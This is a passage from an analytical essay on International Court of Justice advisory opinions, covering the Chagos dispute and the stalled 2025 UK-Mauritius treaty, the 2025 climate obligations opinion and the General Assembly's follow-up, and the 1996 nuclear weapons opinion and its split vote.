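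The UN General Assembly demanded that Britain withdraw "unconditionally" within six months, by 22 November. The Court had left open what everyone else should do, so the Assembly called on UN agencies and other international organisations to recognise the islands as part of Mauritius and not to give effect to anything done in the name of the British Indian Ocean Territory.

Britain complained that the General Assembly's resolution went further than the opinion, and in one important respect it did. The Court had said that the islands were an integral part of the colony of Mauritius when Britain detached them in 1965, whereas the Assembly affirmed that they form part of Mauritius today. Britain's complaint about the six-month deadline was weaker, because the Court had left the Assembly to decide how to carry out decolonisation. Australia may still have been right to call the deadline "manifestly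 unreasonable" for territory with a working military base.

Mauritius had tried to make it easier to vote for the resolution. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Welcomes International Court of Justice Opinion on Chagos Archipelago*, Prime Minister Pravind Jugnauth publicly offered a long-term arrangement that would let the Americans keep the base, with or without Britain. India, which shared the security concerns, could then treat them separately and vote in favour. Britain could also see from the offer what a settlement would look like. Its ambassador, Karen Pierce, replied that Britain had an accord with the United States to keep the islands under British sovereignty until 2036.

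On 5 November, the British government said that neither the opinion nor the resolution had changed the legal situation, and Britain stayed after the deadline passed. In 2020, the UN Secretary-General reported that he was encouraged that the two sides were still in contact, and cited a meeting between Jugnauth and Boris Johnson in London that January (PassBlue, 2020).

### Maps, stamps and a sea boundary

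UN bodies began to apply the resolution. In 2020 the UN changed its map to show the islands as Mauritian (Library of Congress' *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea Confirms Sovereignty of Mauritius* (2021)). The chair of the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission asked the UN's food and agriculture agency how it proposed to carry out the Assembly's instructions, and the agency submitted a paper in May 2021 (IOTC's *Implementation of paragraph 6 of the UNGA Resolution 73/295* (2021)). Later that year the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, voted 77 to six, with 41 abstentions, to recognise the islands as part of Mauritius. It said it would no longer register, distribute or forward stamps issued by the British territory.

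None of this harmed the base. The stamps mattered mainly to collectors, and Britain responded to the vote by repeating that it had no doubt about its sovereignty. But an agency Britain belonged to had decided, over Britain's objection, to treat the acts of a British administration as having no effect.

The most serious blow came from the sea-boundary case between Mauritius and the Maldives, which the two states agreed in 2019 to submit to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The Maldives then objected that Britain was an "indispensable third party" because it claimed the islands, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). It also argued that the chamber had no power to decide who owned them. The Maldives was again invoking the *Monetary Gold* rule, which would normally have ended the case.

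On 28 January 2021 the chamber rejected both objections and let the case proceed. Its reasoning in ITLOS's *Dispute Concerning Delimitation of the Maritime Boundary between Mauritius and Maldives* (2021) ran roughly as follows:

1. An advisory opinion does not bind states, but the Court's findings in it are authoritative and have legal effect.
2. The Court had found that Britain detached the islands unlawfully and had to leave. Britain could not have a valid claim to sovereignty if that was so.
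3. The Court had entrusted the Assembly with completing the decolonisation. The Assembly's statement that the islands belong to Mauritius was therefore relevant to their legal status, in a passage that the Mauritian party Lalit quotes.
4. Britain therefore had no legal interest that could stop the case, and the chamber could treat Mauritius as the state to which the coast belonged.

The second step is open to criticism. The Court justified answering the request partly by saying that the Assembly had not submitted a sovereignty dispute, and the chamber then drew a conclusion about sovereignty from the answer. Britain had argued in its statement of November 2019, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *British Indian Ocean Territory* (2019), that the chamber could not rule on the dispute without Britain's consent. But it is hard to see how Britain could have kept a good title to territory it was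 legally obliged to leave so that Mauritius could complete its decolonisation.

The ruling bound only Mauritius and the Maldives. The chamber drew their boundary in 2023 but rejected Mauritius's claim to seabed more than 200 nautical miles out, according to Fietta's *ITLOS delimits maritime boundary in Mauritius v. Maldives*. The two states were still arguing in November 2026, when Mauritius opposed a Maldivian bid to host the next Commonwealth summit because the Maldives was itself claiming the islands.

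### The treaty of May 2025

Britain and Mauritius opened negotiations in 2022, under a Conservative British government. They held 11 rounds of talks before Labour won the British election of July 2024. The Labour government announced an agreement in principle that October. Mauritius then elected a new government, which reopened the terms. Its prime minister, Navin Ramgoolam, is the son of the premier who accepted the islands' detachment in 1965. The two countries signed the treaty on 22 May 2025.

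| Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Mauritius is sovereign over all the islands, including Diego Garcia |
| The base | Britain runs Diego Garcia for 99 years, with the possibility of an extension |
| Payment | Britain pays Mauritius at least £120 million a year |
| Security | Mauritius keeps foreign forces off the other islands, and Britain can block building in a zone around Diego Garcia |
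| Notice of attacks | Britain informs Mauritius of attacks on other states launched from the base |
| Resettlement | Mauritius may resettle any island except Diego Garcia |

Mauritius obtained the legal title it had sought for decades, and Britain and the United States kept almost everything they used the islands for. The outcome was far from the unconditional withdrawal the Assembly had demanded, but close to what Jugnauth had offered in 2019. The UN Secretary-General welcomed the signing as a significant step towards resolving the dispute.

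The two main British parties disagree about the cost. The Conservatives put the total at £35 billion, and the government has accused them of using false figures. Much of the difference comes from inflation, since £120 million a year for 99 years is about £12 billion at constant prices.

### Why Britain changed its position

Stephen Doughty, the Foreign Office minister responsible for the treaty, defended it in the House of Commons on 13 April 2026. The debate record, Westminster Brief's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026), reports that he said the base had "no legal certainty for future operations" and that Britain might lose the ability to operate it effectively. He said the Conservatives had put sovereignty up for negotiation because they knew this too. He did not claim in the debate that Britain was obeying the Court.

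The shadow foreign secretary replied that Labour had surrendered British territory to please "left-wing lawyer friends" and would pay a fortune to lease back land that Britain already owned. When a Labour member asked how having no treaty would affect access to the base, Doughty declined to speculate, which left his central claim hard to test.

The opinion's authority alone probably did not change Britain's position, because for more than three years after the Court gave it, ministers kept repeating that it was not binding and that they had no doubt about British sovereignty. Britain was also heavily outvoted in the General Assembly in 2017 and 2019, and hardened its position each time. If isolation had been its main concern, it would have changed course sooner.

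Fear of a binding ruling better fits the timing of Britain's talks with Mauritius, which began in 2022. The 2015 arbitral tribunal had left sovereignty undecided, but after the chamber's 2021 ruling Mauritius could bring a new case under the law of the sea and argue that the question was already settled. It might then win binding orders about fishing or navigation around the islands. Such an order would also have deprived ministers of their main defence for rejecting the opinion, which was that it was only advice.

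Critics have good reason to think the danger was smaller than ministers suggested. Britain has opted out of the law of the sea convention's binding procedures on military activities, so a tribunal could hardly have ordered the base to close. Even if the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies followed the postal union's example, as Doughty's supporters might warn, its constitution leaves states free to run their own military radio installations. The base has operated without interruption since 2019, and American B-2 bombers flew in during the 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen.

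The wish to protect the base explains much of the treaty but less of the change in policy, because Britain had wanted to protect the base all along. In 2019 ministers thought it needed British sovereignty, but by 2025 they thought it would be safer on land that belonged to Mauritius, with Mauritius's agreement. They no longer considered Britain's title a sound foundation for a base meant to last another century, most likely because of the opinion and the rulings and votes that built on it. Even without an immediate threat of closure, suppliers, allies and future American governments might all worry about a facility whose legal basis nearly every international body rejected.

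Changes of government matter less than speakers in Parliament implied. The Conservatives started the talks, and Doughty said that their foreign secretary, James Cleverly, had conceded the principle of sovereignty. Labour settled the final terms and may have been readier to sign. The Liberal Democrats, who called the whole process shambolic, did not believe the Conservatives had been close to finishing. But Conservative and Labour governments both pursued a deal, so the policy probably did not come only from Labour's enthusiasm for international law.

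By 2025 Britain was prepared to give up its title to all the islands, including Diego Garcia, and it probably would not have gone so far without the opinion. During the debate a Conservative member recalled that British and Mauritian officials had already discussed sovereignty in January 2009, ten years before the opinion, which is a reason not to give the Court too much credit. But those talks led nowhere, and as late as 2016 Britain was offering to share the management of every island except Diego Garcia.

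### The islanders' objections

The islanders and their descendants, who call themselves Chagossians, had fought Britain in court long before Mauritius went to the UN. In November 2000 Olivier Bancoult, who had been challenging the ban on their return since 1998, won his case in the High Court in London. Britain then gave them the legal right to return, except to Diego Garcia. In 2004 it banned them again by royal order, and in 2008 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the ban. A study that Britain commissioned in 2014 found resettlement possible, though expensive and uncertain. In 2016 the government decided against it, citing cost, difficulty and defence needs.

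Many Chagossians object that two governments have bargained over their homeland without giving them a real say. Under the treaty, their return depends on Mauritius, which can resettle the outer islands but not the one where most of the base stands. Some would prefer to remain under Britain. The Liberal Democrat spokesman in the April debate said that the treaty had again failed to affirm their rights, including the right to return. Doughty answered that Chagossians hold a wide range of views and that many support the treaty as the only realistic route to resettlement.

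The opinion offers little help to islanders who reject Mauritian rule. The Court treated self-determination as a right of the people of the whole colony of Mauritius, so under that reasoning the Chagossians have no separate right to choose a different sovereign. The Court described their forced removal in its account of the facts but left the question of their return to the Assembly. In its follow-up resolution, the Assembly called resettlement urgent and urged Britain not to obstruct it, but did not mention asking the islanders which country they wanted to belong to.

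The House of Lords amended the bill for carrying out the treaty to require the government to hold a referendum of Chagossians within six months, according to UK Parliament's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill*. The referendum would have asked whether the treaty must guarantee their rights, including resettlement, but not whether sovereignty should change hands.

Islanders who oppose the transfer to Mauritius have had mixed results in court. The territory's supreme court ruled that the ban on living there was unlawful, and the British administration appealed. In November 2026, the Court of Appeal in London rejected a claim by Misley Mandarin, who argued that the government should have reconsidered the islanders' right to return before any handover. The judge thought it made no sense to require consultation about keeping things as they were.

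The people Britain expelled from the Chagos Islands are dying. At one funeral in Mauritius, mourners scattered Chagos sand in the tomb of a man who had hoped to die on the islands (*UK-Mauritius Chagos sovereignty deal stalls amid fears of further delays*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026).

### How Washington stopped the treaty

The British government had sought American approval before it signed the deal. Donald Trump had called it "very strong", Doughty recalled, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had welcomed it as a historic agreement. By January 2026 the bill to end British sovereignty had passed the Commons and was nearly through the Lords.

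That month Trump called the transfer "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". He was quarrelling with European leaders over American ambitions to take Greenland, and cited the islands as another reason to acquire it. Relations worsened when Britain at first refused to let American forces use the base to attack Iran. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a London defence institute, also attributes the dispute to Trump learning that Mauritius had received advance notice of a strike on Iran from Diego Garcia. No other account cited here confirms this, but it suggests why a treaty duty to inform Mauritius about attacks might worry an American president.

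The Conservatives had meanwhile found a legal argument in the 1966 agreement with the United States, whose first clause provides that the territory "shall remain under United Kingdom sovereignty" (The Aviationist, 2026). Pierce had used the same commitment against Mauritius in 2019. The Conservatives put down an amendment in the Lords asserting that ratification would breach the agreement, and the government postponed the debate. Chatham House's *UK ratification of the Chagos Archipelago treaty will not violate international law* (2026) argues that the objection misreads the agreement's purpose and context. That may well be right, since the agreement is about making the islands available for defence, and the new treaty would keep Diego Garcia available. But the government accepted that it had to update the agreement before it could ratify the treaty.

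British and American officials finished the text of that update. Doughty told the Commons in April that it was ready for signature, but the change in the president's position had made political agreement impossible. The bill therefore could not pass before the session of Parliament ended, and it had advanced too far for the government to carry it over to the next, so it lapsed in May. In June *The Telegraph* reported that American officials had drafted an alternative, under which the United States would take control of Diego Garcia through its own agreement with Mauritius (cited in Xinhua's *U.S. considering plan to buy Chagos Islands*).

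Trump called the treaty a "terrible deal" at his first meeting with Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in September. On 23 September the defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said that the government was reviewing the agreement and "can't go ahead without American support", ABC News reported.

Mauritius obtained an opinion without Britain's consent, but it still needed Britain to consent to a transfer, because nobody was going to remove Britain from the islands by force. Britain eventually agreed, on terms that protected the base. Mauritius then turned out to need American agreement as well, although the United States had no claim to the islands and had signed no treaty with Mauritius about them. American leverage came from the base and from Britain's dependence on the United States for its defence, so the United States did not have to use its Security Council veto.

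The duty to cooperate in completing the decolonisation also applies to the United States. Its refusal to update an agreement that Britain needs for the transfer is hard to reconcile with that duty, yet it has faced no visible consequences. Third-state duties helped lead Ireland to act on settlement trade, but they have the least effect on a great power that has decided not to act.

Walker, an analyst at the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, argues in *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) that Mauritius gave up its leverage over Washington by repeatedly promising to keep the base open, and so left its decolonisation dependent on American priorities. Mauritius did have little left to offer the Americans once it had accepted the base. But without that promise, it would probably have won fewer votes in 2019 and secured no treaty from Britain.

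### The plan due by the end of 2026

Burnham met Ramgoolam at the Commonwealth summit in Antigua in early November 2026, and they agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. Burnham then told *The Economist* that Britain was discussing with the Americans how to "recast" the arrangement, perhaps drawing on the United States' agreement with Denmark over Greenland. Le Mauricien's *DEBRIEFING POST-CHOGM* reports that the aim was a deal acceptable to Washington, London and Mauritius.

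Prime Minister Ramgoolam answered in the Mauritian parliament on 17 November. According to Le Mauricien's *Souveraineté et décolonisation*, he said that Mauritius must take part in any talks about the base, and that the talks must proceed on the basis of its sovereignty. Otherwise, he said, his government would consider its other options under international law. By early December neither country had announced a plan, and Britain had still not ratified the treaty.

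Ramgoolam has also reminded Burnham that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while ratification is pending. This could make it awkward for Britain to sign a new deal with Washington that left Mauritius out, but it does not oblige Britain to ratify. Santos (2026), in *Chagos Islands Deal Review*, therefore describes the treaty as signed but not in force, though not legally dead.

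Mauritius could return to the General Assembly or look for a tribunal with jurisdiction over some part of the dispute. Either step would put more pressure on Britain, which has already agreed to leave, but little on the United States. Delay is also expensive for Mauritius, whose government had counted on the British payments to help reduce its debt.

The arrangements between Britain and the United States run out in 2036. The two countries could extend them again, as they did in 2016, before the Court gave its opinion. But this time Britain would be promising the use of islands that the Court has told it to leave and that it has agreed, in a signed treaty, belong to Mauritius.

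## Climate obligations in 2025: an opinion addressed to every state

In the climate case, the General Assembly asked what every state must do about greenhouse gas emissions and what follows if a state fails to do it. The requests about Israel and Britain had each concerned one state's conduct. All 15 judges agreed on the climate opinion, which the Court gave on 23 July 2025, but they did not say which governments were breaking the law.

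### A request with no defendant

The judges answered the question about legal consequences by describing the consequences of a breach in general, without deciding who had committed one, though they could have read the question as an invitation to name the largest emitters. Because the Court had no dispute between particular states before it, there was little basis for an objection about consent.

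In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the judges needed only six short paragraphs to decide that they should answer the request. They cited its wide sponsorship and its adoption without a vote as signs of how much UN members wanted an opinion. They recorded only one concern, from a participant who feared that the Court would be making law. They replied that the Court states existing law, although it sometimes has to specify how far a rule extends.

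The United States, China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, all large emitters, sent representatives to the hearings in December 2024. The judges had better evidence than in the case on Israel's wall. They treated the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed scientific body, as the best available science, and they met some of the scientists who wrote them before the hearings. They did not need confidential information from any government to describe duties that apply to all states.

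### Whether the climate treaties are the only law

The main argument in court was about which law applied. Governments have concluded three climate treaties: the 1992 framework convention, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the 2015 Paris Agreement. Under the Paris Agreement, each state writes its own plan for cutting emissions, called a nationally determined contribution.

The United States and other large emitters argued that the climate treaties were *lex specialis*, special law that displaces the general rules on the same subject, and that they left each state largely free to decide how much to cut its emissions. If both arguments were right, a government would have to submit a plan but could hardly break the law by emitting too much.

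The first argument deserved a serious answer because governments had spent decades negotiating the treaties, and a state that had accepted carefully limited duties could fairly object if judges then found stricter ones elsewhere. The Court took its test from the International Law Commission. One rule displaces another only if there is "some actual inconsistency between them", or a sign that the states meant one to exclude the other, so it is not enough that both deal with the same subject.

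The judges found no conflict between the climate treaties and other international law, and no sign that the treaties were meant to exclude it. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and the Paris Agreement both refer to other rules in their preambles. The governments that negotiated them knew what other law existed and could have excluded it. States therefore also have duties under customary law, the law of the sea and human rights law, including a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment.

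This is a sound reading of the treaties, though silence is weak evidence of what governments intended. Some may never have imagined that an old rule about harm to other countries covered the whole atmosphere. The Court softened the result by saying that a state's compliance with the climate treaties suggests it is substantially complying with custom too. Custom therefore matters most for a state outside the treaties, which has to show that its policies meet the customary standard.

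The Court also held that states have limited discretion over what they put in their plans, because all the plans together must be capable of achieving the aims of the Paris Agreement. It identified the main aim as keeping warming to 1.5°C. Russia later objected that the Agreement commits states to stay "well below" 2°C and only to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. Russia described the original text accurately, but the Court also considered the parties' decisions at later conferences, which it held can show how they interpret the treaty. Russia regards those decisions as political.

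### Due diligence and an oil field

Some climate duties require a definite result, such as the duty of each party to the Paris Agreement to submit a plan. The duty to prevent harm requires due diligence instead, because no state can guarantee the condition of the atmosphere. This means a state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent the harm. The Court described the standard for climate change as stringent.

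A wealthy government deciding whether to approve an offshore oil field must first assess what harm the field might do. According to IISD, a sustainable development think tank, the Court held that such assessments must cover possible downstream effects, so this one would include emissions from burning the oil as well as from pumping it. The government must then consider the result in light of current science and its own climate plan, and consult other states where necessary. If it approves the field, it must set rules for the company and enforce them.

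A government that does all this may not have broken the duty even if its emissions rise more than it expected. But a government may well have broken it if it never counts the emissions from burning the oil, or if it sets limits and does not check them. The standard is also higher for rich states than for poor ones, because what a state can reasonably do depends partly on its capabilities.

The same reasoning covers private emitters. An oil company's emissions are not automatically the state's acts, but the state is responsible for failing to regulate the company. The University of Sussex's *What does the International Court of Justice ruling mean* quotes the Court's list of conduct that "may constitute an internationally wrongful act", which includes producing fossil fuels, granting exploration licences and paying subsidies. The word "may" matters because the Court did not ban oil production.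 It treated the breach of a duty, not the emission itself, as the wrongful act.

### What a claim for reparation would need

A state that breaches its climate duties must stop the wrongful conduct and may have to guarantee that it won't be repeated. It may also owe full reparation to injured states. The United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024) lists three forms of reparation: restoring what was damaged, paying compensation, and giving satisfaction, which can be a formal apology.

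Large emitters had reason to worry about this part of the opinion. The judges found that the ordinary rules of responsibility apply to climate change, so a state cannot escape responsibility just because many others have contributed to the same harm. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin also notes that the Court regarded the duties to protect the climate as *erga omnes*, owed to all states.

But a claimant would still have a great deal to prove. A Pacific island state seeking compensation for a harbour destroyed by a storm, for example, would have to show that a particular government had breached a duty and that the breach had a sufficiently direct and certain causal link to the damage. Scientists can estimate how much warming has increased the risk of such a storm and how much a country has emitted, but it is harder to establish how much of the damage came from the emissions that due diligence would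 have prevented.

The island state would also need a court that could hear the claim. It could not sue the United States before the ICJ over the harbour without American consent. The Assembly avoided the consent principle by asking a general question, but the principle applies again when one state claims money from another.

### The resolution of May 2026

Vanuatu led a follow-up resolution, which went through 11 rounds of consultations over four months. The consensus of 2023 did not last. SLYCAN Trust's *From Opinion to Resolution* (2026) describes a sustained diplomatic campaign to block the text. France 24's *UN General Assembly backs world court climate ruling, US among nations opposing* (2026) reports that the sponsors toned it down under pressure from major emitters.

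The most important proposal they dropped was an international register of damage, similar to the one the Assembly had set up for Israel's wall. They also gave the Secretary-General the modest task of reporting in 2027, using existing resources, on ways to advance compliance. The Assembly will return to the subject in its 2028 session. Climate Rights International, a campaign group, complained in *UN* (2026) that this follow-up excludes any assessment of whether states are complying. The European Union, which supported the resolution, wanted this exclusion and told the Assembly that the report should not determine any state's responsibility.

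The sponsors kept language calling on all states to comply with their climate obligations "as identified by the Court". Opponents proposed four amendments, and the Assembly voted on the first two together. *General Assembly* (2026), UN Transcripts' machine-generated record of the 20 May debate, gives the votes.

| Proposed change | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add Paris Agreement terms on finance; revise the paragraph on energy | 53 | 91 | 20 |
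| Delete the follow-up item for 2028 | 33 | 100 | 23 |
| Weaken the call to comply, so that states need only consider the Court's views "as appropriate" | 34 | 97 | 26 |

The last proposal, from Saudi Arabia, would have done the most damage to the opinion's authority, because it would have let each government decide which of the Court's views were appropriate. The amendment on finance had broader appeal. Algeria complained that the sponsors had emphasised emissions cuts but omitted rich countries' duty to help pay for them. India cited the same omission as one reason for abstaining.

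The resolution then passed by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. China, France and Britain voted in favour, while Russia and the United States voted against, along with Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Saudi Arabia and Yemen (UN General Assembly, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2026).

The United States objected to both the opinion and the resolution. It insisted that the climate treaties were the only source of climate obligations, the argument the Court had rejected. It called the duty to prevent harm to the global climate legally wrong and an intrusion on each state's right to run its own energy policy. It pointed out that the opinion did not come from a case between consenting states, and it accused the sponsors of treating the judges' conclusions as binding.

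Israel raised consent more directly when the debate resumed on 4 June. According to UN Transcripts, its representative said that calling on states to comply with an advisory opinion blurred the line between the Court's advisory role and its consent-based power to decide cases. The consent objection had played no part in court but reappeared in the Assembly.

The objection is weaker than it sounds because the Assembly can only recommend. It called on states to comply with "their respective obligations under international law", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Strengthens Fight against Climate Change*. If the Court misread the law, those obligations are narrower than the Court thought, and a state can say so. Russia and Saudi Arabia had a better case when they accused the sponsors of being selective. Canada shared that complaint but voted in favour.

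The clearest example concerns countries that may disappear under the sea. The Court had said only that a state would "not necessarily" lose its statehood if one of its constituent elements, such as its territory, disappeared. The Assembly's resolution affirmed that statehood continues despite rising seas. Green (2026), in *The Power of 'Constructive Misreading'*, considers this to go far beyond the Court's conclusion. The stronger wording helps Pacific states politically, but a government that dislikes it can now attack the resolution without attacking the Court.

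### Norway and the Netherlands in court

Judges elsewhere began to use the opinion before the Assembly had endorsed it. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights decided *Greenpeace Nordic v. Norway*. Campaigners had challenged licences for oil exploration in the Barents Sea, which Norway had granted in 2016 without fully assessing their effect on the climate. The court drew on the ICJ's opinion, among other international rulings, to explain what such an assessment must include. It said a government must count the emissions from burning the oil, even if it is burned abroad.

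The judges still found that Norway had not violated human rights, because the government could make the assessment later, before it allowed any production. The opinion helped define the procedure Norway has to follow but did not stop the drilling. It was also not the only source for the assessment requirement, since Britain's Supreme Court had reached a similar conclusion about an oil project in 2024.

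In January 2026 the district court in The Hague went further in Greenpeace's case over Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. It held that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the islanders from climate change and ordered the government to set binding targets for cutting emissions. The judges cited the ICJ's opinion, but they based their decision on the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the Netherlands. Dutch courts had also ordered the government to cut emissions long before the opinion, so Greenpeace might have won without it.

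Both cases show how a general opinion can affect a particular government. The ICJ states the rule, and another court with power over that government applies it. Vishal Prasad, who leads the student group that began the campaign for the opinion, expects more such lawsuits, according to the International Bar Association's *Climate crisis*. But they are most likely to succeed in countries that already let judges overrule ministers on climate policy, which most of the largest emitters do not.

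### American withdrawal from the climate treaties

Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In January 2026 he also ordered the country to leave the 1992 framework convention and the IPCC, as part of a withdrawal from 66 international bodies.

This retreat began six months before the Court gave its opinion, and the Court's unanimous finding that states have a legal duty to cooperate on the climate did not slow it. Under the Court's reasoning, a government that leaves the treaties still has customary duties and must show that it is meeting them. The United States denies that such duties exist, and no international court can make it defend that position without its consent.

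Leaving the treaties may still weaken the American legal argument. A government that says the climate treaties are the only law, and then leaves them, is claiming to have no international climate obligations. Few other states have made that claim. Even Russia and Saudi Arabia, which voted with the United States, told the Assembly that they remained committed to the treaties.

### What the general wording gained and lost

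The general question helped Vanuatu most at the beginning, when it allowed the General Assembly to adopt the request without a vote. It also brought the large emitters into court and made it easier for the judges to agree. The Court had split 11–4 on the legality of Israel's occupation, where it had to apply the law to one state, but its climate opinion was unanimous. This helps lawyers in later cases because their opponents have no dissenting judges to quote on the main findings.

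The wording made less difference to the final vote. The climate resolution won 141 votes, compared with 139 for the resolution on Israel's duties to UN agencies and 150 for the one on Israel's wall. Governments that had accepted a general question became more cautious once the answer applied to them. Australia and Canada voted for the resolution but reserved the right to disagree with parts of the opinion.

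The larger problem is that a government can support the opinion without changing anything. Suriname co-sponsored the resolution and said in the same debate that it would continue to develop its oil and gas. Timor-Leste voted in favour while reserving its right to use its natural resources. Both may be acting lawfully, since they are poor countries with small emissions and the Court expects more of richer states. But the opinion does not settle whether they are, and a large emitter can take a similar position with much less justification.

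In May 2026 the United States could remind the Assembly that the Court had not found any state in breach of its climate obligations. Britain could not respond to the Chagos opinion that way, because the Court had told it to leave a particular territory and other governments could see that it was still there. A sponsor that wants to change one great power's behaviour would need to ask a second, more specific question, and would probably lose much of the support that the first one attracted.

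## Nuclear weapons in 1996: an opinion on force and national survival

In July 1996 the Court gave an opinion on nuclear weapons, which all five permanent members of the Security Council possess and treat as the last guarantee of their survival. The question was about the use of force, and although it named no country, it plainly concerned a few powerful ones. The opinion is therefore the closest precedent for asking the Court about any technology that great powers tie to their survival, as they may come to do with AI.

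### Two requests from one campaign

The Court had two requests about nuclear weapons before it. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* (1996), the French judge Gilbert Guillaume traced both to the World Court Project, a campaign that an association of lawyers launched with other groups in 1992. Peace and Health Blog's *30 Years Later* (2026) recounts that a doctors' organisation concentrated on the health question, while the lawyers pushed for a request from the General Assembly. The World Health Organization (WHO) voted for its request in May 1993, and the Assembly voted for its own in December 1994.

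Judge Guillaume wondered whether requests that campaigners had promoted so heavily could still be said to come from the bodies that adopted them. The judges had received thousands of letters. But no government raised the objection in court, and he did not press it. The Court would not look into the origins of a request once the Assembly had adopted it.

The WHO's request failed because its question fell outside the agency's activities. Its members had tried to link the question to health by arguing that no health service could cope with a nuclear attack, so prevention was the only treatment, and prevention required clarity about the law.

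The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) replied that the WHO could take only the preventive steps its constitution allowed. The WHO's own experts had said in 1987 that outlining the political steps to remove the nuclear threat was not their role. The Court added that questions about force and disarmament belong to the UN itself. Otherwise, any agency could ask about a weapon's legality just by showing that the weapon might affect its work.

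### What the nuclear states argued

Britain, France, Russia and the United States took part in the Assembly's case, but China did not. The Western powers first asked the Court not to answer. The United States called the question "vague and abstract" and said that an opinion would not help the Assembly and might undermine disarmament talks. States usually object that a request conceals a dispute, but here some objected that there was no specific dispute.

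In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the International Court of Justice replied that it could answer abstract questions without writing "scenarios" of nuclear war. It had heard opposing predictions about the disarmament talks and had no way of choosing between them.

Consent came up again when states argued the substance of the question. The Assembly had asked whether international law "permitted" nuclear weapons. Some states objected to that wording, arguing that a state is free to act unless it has accepted a rule against doing so. They cited the Permanent Court's 1927 judgment in the *Lotus* case and the Court's own statement in 1986 that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. On this view, a great power that has never agreed to give up a weapon may use it.

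The judges avoided ruling on that theory, because the nuclear states had accepted, or at least not disputed, that humanitarian law limited what they could do with the weapons. They argued instead that some uses would comply with it:

- **Treaties.** The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accepts that five states have nuclear weapons, and those states have promised not to use them against most others, with exceptions. The exceptions would make no sense if every use were already illegal.
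- **Practice.** No state had used the weapons since 1945 because the circumstances that might justify it had not arisen, and not because states thought the law forbade it.
- **Limited use.** Britain said that a small nuclear weapon fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill few civilians.
- **Proportionality.** Britain's attorney general argued that a state must measure its response against the threat it faces. If a victim lost its only effective defence because the aggressor had hit hard enough, the law would be "an aggressor's charter".

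### The findings and the votes

Fourteen judges heard the case, one short of a full bench.

| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| The Court should answer the request | 13–1 |
| No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No rule bans them completely and everywhere | 11–3 |
| Nuclear force that breaches the Charter's ban on force and does not qualify as self-defence is unlawful | Unanimous |
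| Any threat or use must also comply with humanitarian law and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| Threat or use would "generally" be unlawful, but the Court can reach no definite conclusion for an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival is at stake | 7–7, decided by the President |
| States must negotiate in good faith, and conclude, nuclear disarmament | Unanimous |

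The finding that there is no complete ban disappointed the campaigners. They had relied on old treaties against poison, but states had never understood them to cover nuclear weapons. They had also cited Assembly resolutions, beginning in 1961, that called nuclear weapons illegal. The Court said such resolutions can be evidence of custom, but too many states had voted against the ones on nuclear weapons or abstained.

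The judges also said that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. One example they gave was a threat meant to make another state follow or avoid certain political or economic paths. They declined to rule on deterrence as a policy.

The tied vote concerned a question that falls under two bodies of law. One governs when a state may use force, including in self-defence. The other, humanitarian law, governs how a state may fight, whoever started the war. It forbids attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers, and causing unnecessary suffering. The judges thought the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these rules, but they did not have enough information to say that every possible use would break them. The states that defended small, "clean" weapons had not explained exactly when they would use them, or why the fighting would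 not escalate. The Court then cited each state's right to survival and many governments' long reliance on deterrence, and left the question open.

### How judges voted no for opposite reasons

The paragraph that split the Court contained both the general finding of illegality and the clause about survival. The Guyanese judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen explained in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* (1996) that the judges could not vote on the two separately. A judge who objected strongly to either had to vote against both.

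Shahabuddeen, Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma voted no because they thought the paragraph too lenient. Koroma, from Sierra Leone, argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996) that any use of nuclear weapons would violate humanitarian law. He accused the majority of inventing a category, the "survival of the State", outside the Charter's limits on force. Each government would then decide for itself whether its survival was in danger. The Nuremberg tribunal had rejected that idea in 1946, when it held that courts must be able to review a plea of self-defence.

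Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American vice-president, voted no because he thought some uses of nuclear weapons were clearly lawful. In his *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* (1996), he accepted that a state could not lawfully kill millions of people by destroying cities. But he thought it might lawfully use a nuclear depth charge against a submarine that was about to fire nuclear missiles. He called it "astounding" that the Court had no opinion on the age's most important question about the use of force.

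Schwebel's main example was the Gulf War. In January 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, against using chemical or biological weapons, and deliberately left the impression that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons ready but did not use them. Aziz later told the UN's chief weapons inspector that the warning had been decisive, though the inspector advised caution about Aziz's account. Schwebel considered the threat lawful and desirable. The threat shows that a government may want nuclear deterrence for more than its own survival, but it fits the survival clause badly because the survival of the United States was not at stake.

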